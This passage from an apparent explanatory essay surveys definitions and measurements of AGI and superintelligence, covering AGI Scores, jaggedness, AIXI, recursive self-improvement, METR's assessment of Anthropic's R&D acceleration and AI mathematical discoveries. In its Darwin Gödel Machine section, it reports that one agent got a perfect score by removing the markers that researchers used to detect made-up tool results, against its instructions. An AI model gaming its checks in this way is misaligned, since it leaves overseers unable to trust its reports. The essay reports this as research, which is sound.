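| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | **27%** | **57%** |

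Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as an address mentioned this morning or the ending of a draft novel discussed yesterday. Both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the models must relearn the context in every session.

A harness that saves notes to a file would get around some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". Their examples are using enormous prompts to make up for a model's lack of lasting memory and a search tool to make up for its unreliable recall. They want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, and they think a system that compensates for a missing ability only appears general.

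Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit this is a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. A model with a good note-taking tool could therefore do well on memory in their profile but badly on memory in the AGI Score. Both groups define AGI by performance, but they disagree about whether it matters how a system achieves that performance.

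The "well-educated adult" is also more capable than the phrase suggests. Sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in all ten areas, not simply someone with a degree, so most graduates would presumably fall short of the AGI standard.

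*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. If memory storage were worth 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 51%.

The AGI Scores are old. In August 2026, the project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The index doesn't convert into an AGI Score, but the rise makes it very likely that 57% understates what the best current models can do. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games and would probably earn that point. A current model's score for memory storage is much harder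 to predict, because it depends partly on whether the tester counts the notes file.

### What jaggedness does to a threshold

Researchers call a model's profile jagged when, for example, it has tens in mathematics and a zero in memory. People's abilities are uneven too, but a jagged model's strengths and weaknesses fall in different places from theirs.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index of how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. A result of +1 means the model is one standard deviation better than the average person. They cap results at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extremely superhuman ability can't dominate the index. The jaggedness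 index is the standard deviation of the model's results across tasks, so a model that is equally good or equally bad at everything scores 0.

Their worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the first ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
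| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

If the threshold for AGI is average human performance, Gemini 2.5 Pro passes when we average its two results but fails when it has to pass both tests. Two tests are far too few to classify a real model, but the same problem arises with any number. An average can hide a severe weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could get an AGI Score of 90% while scoring zero on memory storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

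Morris and her colleagues prefer to set a system's AGI level by its weakest abilities, while recognizing that it may be much better at some tasks. This measure leaves out the system's strongest abilities, which may matter more. A system with very uneven abilities could transform some industries long before its weakest ones reached the level of AGI. By the time they do, the system will already be far beyond that level at other tasks, which is why Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

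The jaggedness in this example also depends partly on which people Gemini 2.5 Pro is compared with. The AIME figure compares it with people who enter a difficult mathematics competition, whom the paper treats as experts, while the ARC figure compares it with ordinary people. Most adults would get almost nothing right on the AIME. If Gemini were compared with them instead, its mathematics result would probably reach the cap of 3, and its jaggedness index would rise from 1.50 to about 2.0 without any change in the model.

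Performance is also uneven within tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this unevenness in terms of "holes" that users can't see, where a small change in wording or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model's percentile for "consulting" is therefore itself an average, and users may not know whether the model will do better or worse than that average on a particular job.

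Morris and colleagues think jaggedness is likely to last, but they concede that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its weaknesses. Until one does, jaggedness is a particular obstacle to ASI, which has to be superhuman in virtually every domain. A single persistent weakness, like the one GPT-5 has with memory, could keep an otherwise exceptional system from qualifying.

### Averaging over every possible task

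One response to arguments over which tasks to include is to include all of them. The Legg-Hutter score does this. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. An environment is a world together with a task, and "computable" means that a program could simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. In words, the score is how well the agent does in every possible world, with simpler worlds counting for more.

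A toy version has only three tasks, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that is perfect at the third task and useless at the others scores 0.125 × 1 = 0.125. A generalist that is half-good at all three scores 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.4375, which is 3.5 times as high.

However, a specialist in the *first* task would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. The score rises with both breadth and skill at simple tasks, and in a toy example this small, the simplest task dominates the score.

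The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. If another language had a very short command for the third task and needed three bits for the first, those two weights would swap. The specialist in the third task would then rise from 0.125 to 0.5 and overtake the generalist, who would stay at 0.4375. Switching languages changes a program's length by a limited amount, because a translator of fixed size can convert one language into the other. Theorists therefore often treat the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice.

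The agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score is called AIXI, or Universal AI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones more probability. It updates these probabilities from its observations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs based on evidence. At each step, it takes the action that leads to the most long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

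For example, AIXI might face two levers, one of which has given a reward three times in a row. A program in which that lever always gives a reward is shorter than one in which it stops after three, so AIXI gives the shorter program more weight and keeps pulling the lever. It will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that assumed from the start that the lever would stop would do better in a world where it did. But no agent does better than AIXI on the weighted average over all worlds. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will try the other lever whenever it expects the information to bring at least as much reward as it gives up by trying it.

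Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to weigh infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever finish running. Researchers have designed approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the brute-force ones need rapidly increasing amounts of it for modest gains. AIXI is also flawed as a description of a real-world agent, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can't represent a world that contains it. A recent extension of the theory addresses this problem.

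AIXI gives machine intelligence a well-defined upper limit, but it is difficult to compare with actual models. Because AIXI is a way of learning, Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with a finished model already trained on internet text. A more specialised method might beat AIXI on a narrow benchmark, but AIXI eventually does better as the range of tasks grows, provided it gets the same training data.

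### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

*From AGI to ASI* borrows the idea of a continuum from the Legg-Hutter score, but defines its two levels by comparison with people. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI in the Levels framework, but the two are not quite the same, because Competent AGI must match the median *skilled* adult. For corporate tax returns, for example, the median skilled adult is a professional, while the median human can't prepare one.

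They say an ASI should at least reliably outperform a hypothetical, well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of expert-level people working for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It should also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". If the group had 20,000 members, the ASI would have to do better in one year than the group could in ten, which is 200,000 person-years of work. It would have to do this for virtually every kind of task that people care about.

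They compare ASI with large organisations to avoid having to define where an individual ASI ends and a collective begins. That line is hard to draw because digital systems are easy to copy, and a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They define a group's performance as the best it could achieve by any arrangement, including leaving the job to its best member. This covers tasks like chess, where ten thousand good players together may be no better than Magnus Carlsen.

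The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep changing the standard that machines are compared with. In the extreme case, without that limit, the experts could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one.

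This is a much higher bar than level 5 of the Levels framework, which requires only beating every individual. The machine that outperforms every person at aircraft design but not Boeing would, if it were equally good at everything else, be an ASI by the 2023 definition but not by the 2026 one. Legg and Allan Dafoe are authors of both papers, so two unrelated groups using the word differently can't explain the change.

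Many systems could fall between the median person and a research field of experts, and so be neither AGI nor ASI in this sense. Genewein and colleagues write that a system that performed at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence between their two definitions. They don't name it because they don't need finer distinctions for their purposes. Those distinctions would be needed to decide whether such a system counted as superintelligent. The case is likely to be common, since a system has to pass through expert level before it can beat whole organisations, unless it improves in a very large jump.

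They also considered defining ASI by "human obsolescence", meaning that a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They rejected this definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, if people with help from AI can keep contributing far into the superhuman range. They also thought it invited misunderstanding, because even if people could no longer improve the system's thinking, people would still have to use it to produce things they find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

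### Could anyone test for an ASI?

Nobody could run the comparison that Genewein and colleagues describe. The experts would have to forget everything learned in their fields since 2010, and paying 20,000 of them an assumed $150,000 a year for ten years would cost $30 billion for a single task.

The historical record might serve as a partial substitute. Many specialised research fields have tens of thousands of members, and we know roughly what they achieved between 2010 and 2020. A developer could train a system only on material from before 2010, since a model that had read later papers might repeat the answer, then give it a problem from one of these fields and see how far it got in a year. A system that did worse than the real field would fail the test, but doing better would not necessarily be enough to pass, because real fields duplicate work, compete for grants and pursue many problems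 at once, whereas the group in the definition is well coordinated and works on only one.

The demand for speed is also hard to meet when a task depends on real-world experiments. Genewein and colleagues list real time among the fundamental limits on any ASI, because experiments on living things, economies and the weather can't be sped up unless someone can simulate these systems accurately enough. If finding out whether a treatment works means following patients for ten years, an ASI can't get the result in one. Unless it finds a cleverer way to answer the question, the tenfold speed-up can apply only to tasks where thinking is the slow part.

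Even the 2023 standard of outperforming every individual is hard to verify. A sample of a few thousand people is large enough to estimate median ability well, but not the ability of the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

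Showing that a system hasn't reached a given level is easier than showing that it has. For AGI, Morris and colleagues note, testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They propose a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks, and would accept a system as general for practical purposes once its remaining failures were rare and obscure. The same approach could work for ASI, with organisations in place of individuals. Any company or laboratory that still did its own work better than the system could would be evidence against the claim, which would become more credible as such organisations became harder to find. But testers would still have to judge whose work was better, which is fairly easy for a proof or a bridge and much harder for a foreign policy.

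The definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected would be more practical to test. Researchers could give the same problems to the system alone and to the system working with a team of experts, and measure whether the experts improved the results. They would not need to reconstruct 2010 or find the best person in the world. The test could still mislead if the tasks were too easy, since people also have nothing to add to a perfect player of noughts and crosses, and the experts might make the results worse by overruling the system when it was right. But with hard enough problems from enough fields, the test would directly measure how much human thinking still contributes.

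## Recursive self-improvement and how much of it happens now

A compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they can run it on its own source code. If the compiler is good at making programs fast, the result is a faster compiler. But running the faster compiler on the same source code just produces another copy of itself, so the improvement happens only once.

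Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires each new AI to contribute more than the last one did to building its successor. Suppose a model saves its developers 10% of their time, and the next model, which they build with its help, saves them 20%. This is recursive because the new model is better at helping to improve models. If the new model also saved only 10%, AI would still be helping to build AI, but its contribution would not be growing.

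### Three grades of self-improvement

The definition doesn't specify how much of the work AI does. In assisted research, people do the work and use AI for parts of it, such as finding a bug. In directed research, people choose the question and judge the result, while AI carries out the steps in between. In autonomous research, AI runs the whole cycle, which includes deciding what to try, training its successor and judging whether the successor is good enough.

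Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and the company says that "we are not there yet". Under the wider definition, much weaker systems could qualify, so two people can agree about what a laboratory's models do and still disagree about whether RSI has begun.

Ordinary learning doesn't count under either definition. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at maths problems, but engineers wrote the training procedure, and the procedure works no better at the end than at the beginning. The same is true of a program that becomes superhuman at a board game by playing against itself.

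One-off optimization comes closer to recursive self-improvement. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on the company's Gemini models, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, cutting training time by about 1%. An AI thus helped to build its successor. But unless the successor is better at finding such savings, the process is more like the compiler than a self-improving loop.

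RSI can also happen without an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid, accelerating rise in capability. The gains may shrink each round even as better AI contributes more, because researchers have already made the easy improvements. If the first round makes a system 10% better and each later round brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the system levels off about 21% above where it started. Genewein and colleagues note that a self-improvement loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises as capability grows. But in finite systems, frictions usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows when that would happen with AI research.

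### How AI can make better AI

Genewein and colleagues write that recursive improvement can work through an AI's code and design, its training data, and the way many agents divide up work.

Code and design range from the learning algorithm to the software that spreads a training run across thousands of chips. The report gives rough yearly figures for how much this kind of work has mattered: computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these rates make "effective compute" grow about elevenfold a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

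AI that writes better training code directly affects only the last of these factors, algorithmic progress. If it doubled the pace of that progress, from a threefold gain each year to a ninefold one, effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. Assuming every tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar step in capability, overall progress would be only about 45% faster. To double the pace of overall progress while hardware and spending grew at their old rates, algorithmic progress would have to become about 3.2 times as fast.

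A model can also help improve the training data for the next one. As with the synthetic ARC puzzles, a developer can have a model attempt hard maths problems and train the next model on the successful attempts. The new model solves some problems that the old one always failed, so it can produce training data for still harder problems. Genewein and colleagues think something like this is plausibly already happening with models that reason at length before answering. This method works best where software can check the answers. In a field like history or strategy, where software usually can't, the next model might learn the old model's mistakes.

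Because software is easy to copy, developers can divide research among many AI agents. One agent can propose an experiment, ten can write the code for different versions of it, and another can look for errors in the results. When a better model becomes available, the developer can install it in all twelve at once, whereas a human team would have to train each member separately. Adding agents may still help little if they duplicate one another's work or all have to wait for the same chips.

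### A machine that changes only with proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for doing its job and runs a proof searcher alongside it. Its designers supply axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the machine's own code, what they know about its environment, and its goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The proof searcher works through possible proofs one after another, looking for a proof that switching to a certain new program now would bring more expected reward than continuing with the present one. If it finds one, the machine switches.

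Keeping the present program includes continuing to search for something better, so a successful proof also shows that, according to the axioms, it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. The new program can replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher, so the machine can improve how it improves itself.

A Gödel machine that sorts long lists might prove that a different sorting method always takes fewer steps, and adopt it. This is possible because mathematicians can describe sorting exactly. But if the machine fixes bugs in other people's software, whether a new tool for searching through files would help it depends on which bugs people report next year, and nobody knows how to write axioms that would settle that.

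Even when a proof exists, a search through all possible proofs could take far too long to find it. Gödel's results also imply that, in any consistent system rich enough to describe such a machine, some true statements have no proof, so the machine may have to skip changes that would help. The design gives a very strong guarantee, but nobody has built a practical machine that provides it.

### A machine that changes and then tests

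Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used experiments instead of proofs. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats a short cycle.

1. The archive starts with one agent, which consists of a language model and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high test scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
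3. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a change to the parent's harness. The parent then edits its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive along with its score, and the system returns to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source software. The original agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ones a good engineer might make, such as reading selected lines of a file instead of all of it, or writing several possible fixes and choosing the best.

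Two comparisons help to show why it worked. In one, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every change, so improved agents never edited code for the next generation. Scores rose less, which is direct evidence of recursion. The agents that had become better at fixing other software were also better at modifying themselves. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest agent, and scores again rose less. A change that lowers the score at first can be a step towards a better agent, and the archive keeps it available.

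The system improved only its harness. It didn't change the language model's weights, the tests, the rule for picking parents or the goal, all of which people had chosen. Rewriting the harness can help a model use what it learned in training, but it can't teach the model everything it failed to learn, so the gains probably have a limit. The improved harness also helped when the researchers put different language models inside it, which suggests that the changes were more than tricks suited to one model.

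Testing also doesn't provide the guarantee that a proof would. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from making up the results of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up results, even though its instructions forbade this.

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran without human steering between rounds, but it covered only a very small part of AI development. At a company like Anthropic, AI contributes to nearly every part of development, but people still do much of the steering. A claim about self-improvement should therefore specify which parts of the system improve and how much people contribute.

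### What the laboratories count

Code is the easiest thing for an AI company to measure. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, although Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

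One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. If engineers spend half their time on it and AI makes that half eight times as fast, they finish the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the work then takes most of their day. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Thomas Kwa draws a stronger conclusion from the same figure. He works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. For instance, if research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code means twice as much research.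 But this is a strong assumption about quality, since AI can easily produce long-winded code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his maths but no other person did.

In September 2026, Anthropic published something closer to a measure of RSI in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" still means working under human supervision, so the index mainly tracks a move from assisted to directed research. Anthropic also acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. If those models judge from written records, they could easily miss an idea that a researcher worked out with a colleague in conversation and then typed in as a one-line request.

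OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

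These figures measure input, so an agent that takes six hours on a job adds three times as much to the total as one that finishes it in two. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also found that researchers were running more experiments, but it had acquired much more computing power.

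Success rates are more informative. Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at researchers' tasks, at several levels of difficulty. However, among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the results exclude unclear outcomes.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Some of the success rates OpenAI has measured are rising, so its results are not all flat. But none of its published figures show how much faster its models are improving, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

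### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5.

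METR considers these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individual researchers doesn't speed up the company by the same factor. For example, two researchers who each write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may then wait a week for the same chips.

In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose whether experienced open-source developers could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster. In METR's 2026 follow-up, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though neither result rules out a slowdown. The true benefit could be much larger, because the follow-up missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

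Self-reported gains from AI also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks that weren't worth their time before. A researcher who makes 20 charts in the time two used to take is ten times as fast, but probably didn't need most of the charts.

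These problems affected an earlier judgment about recursive self-improvement. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

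### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

A better measure would track how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic has adopted such a standard. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and invited METR to examine the claim.

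METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff investigated for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

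The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slope before and after October 2025. The result depends a good deal on which models are included.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main figure, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
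| The same approach with other companies' models added | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The figures for other companies' models and for the range of analyses come from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The unreleased models matter because they are the most recent points on the graph. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump. They do make it less likely, but there are only three of them, and outsiders can't test them.

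Faster AI progress would not by itself show that AI was causing it. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a method any laboratory could adopt. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration there. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration.

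Taken at face value, METR's estimates imply that AI multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, slightly less than a doubling. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and 2 / 1.2 is about 1.7. If other causes contributed the same amount, the total pace would have to reach 2.4 for AI alone to have doubled it, which is well within the range METR considers possible. The calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, and including it would raise the multiple.

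The evidence available in November casts doubt on Anthropic's August claim but doesn't clearly refute it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold but agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

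METR's own estimate may be too high, for two reasons. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the tasks that AI companies can most easily train models to do. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. However, METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

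Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis. METR's judgment deserves considerable trust because METR is independent and had unusual access, but readers have little else to go on when estimating the share due to AI.

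### How much people still do

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs, though, that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI's data give some idea of which parts of research people still do. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. People set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

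There is also reasonable evidence that the process is recursive in the wider sense. At Anthropic, Claude's estimated share of the work has grown with successive models, and METR thinks that AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown too. It is much harder to say whether the same is true elsewhere. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that nearly all the useful information comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Better tests may be hard to develop, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

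Recursive self-improvement can distinguish superintelligence from AGI only if the criterion requires a system to carry out most of AI development autonomously. If assisted research counts, models that still need help with an afternoon's work already meet the criterion. Autonomy in one part of AI development is not enough either, because the Darwin Gödel Machine was already autonomous in that way.

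Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027, with that research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident because its view had changed several times during the investigation.

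The extrapolation assumes that the last quarter of the work will be about as easy to automate as the first. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Those tasks include choosing what to study and recognising a promising result. The published measurements give very little evidence of how well AI does either.

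## Producing new knowledge independently

People still choose most of the questions in AI research and decide which results to pursue. A system that produced new knowledge on its own, as ASI supposedly would, would have to make those choices as well as find the answers. Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where there are long public lists of unsolved problems and software can check a proof.

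### What to ask about a claimed discovery

Multiplying two random hundred-digit numbers on a computer almost certainly produces a fact that nobody has written down. The fact is new and true, and the computer calculated it without help, but nobody would call it a discovery. Judging a discovery therefore requires considering what kind of result it is, as well as whether it is new and true, who chose the problem, and how much people steered the work.

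Often only a specialist can tell whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten used earlier ideas without proper credit. One of these two gives a better estimate of how tightly balls can pack together in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that the mathematician Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, and Miller accuses OpenAI of what amounts to plagiarism. The estimate was still an improvement, so a result can be new even if its main idea was already published.

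New results from language models may be false, because the models write wrong proofs that look right. In the First Proof challenge, experts set ten research-level problems. By one estimate in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the models together solved about eight, but they also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI was confident about one submission that specialists later judged incorrect.

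Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Software checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects any that doesn't follow. It can't check whether the statement being proved matches the problem people wanted to solve, so a person has to do that.

The people who choose the problems can also hide the failures. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it tried before announcing its ten results. Steering is everything people do after choosing the problems, such as suggesting an approach, moving computing power to the most promising attempts, or turning raw output into a paper.

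Discoveries also differ in kind. The study of fluids has examples of four kinds:

1. Recombining known concepts. An engineer applies a standard method for water to a new flow of honey and gets an estimate that nobody had before.
2. Solving a problem that somebody else posed. A mathematician proves that a certain equation for fluids can break down.
3. Posing a fruitful problem. After Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians asked whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and the question occupied them for about 90 years.
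4. Forming a new concept. Leray widened what counts as a solution to include flows that might not be smooth, and proved that solutions in this generalized sense exist.

The kinds overlap. A hard problem may force somebody to invent a concept, and nearly every solution recombines old ideas to some extent.

### A search with a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that shortened Gemini's training, also searches for new mathematics. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its output. Gemini models suggest changes, the system runs and scores each changed version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes.

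In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires. Anyone can check it by working through the algebra. Nobody had to steer the search once it was running, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring program.

Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as an example of AI finding solutions that go beyond its training data. The example is fair, but AlphaEvolve needs a score to improve its answers, so it works only when someone can already write code that measures how good an answer is. It therefore cannot decide which questions are worth asking.

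### Erdős's unsolved problems

Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős lists 1,217, of which 652 were still unsolved in September 2026. Some of the problems have been central to whole branches of mathematics, while others stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. According to TechSpot, when OpenAI and the company Harmonic said in January that their systems had solved one of them, some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work.

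A more impressive result came from an internal OpenAI model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. The model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

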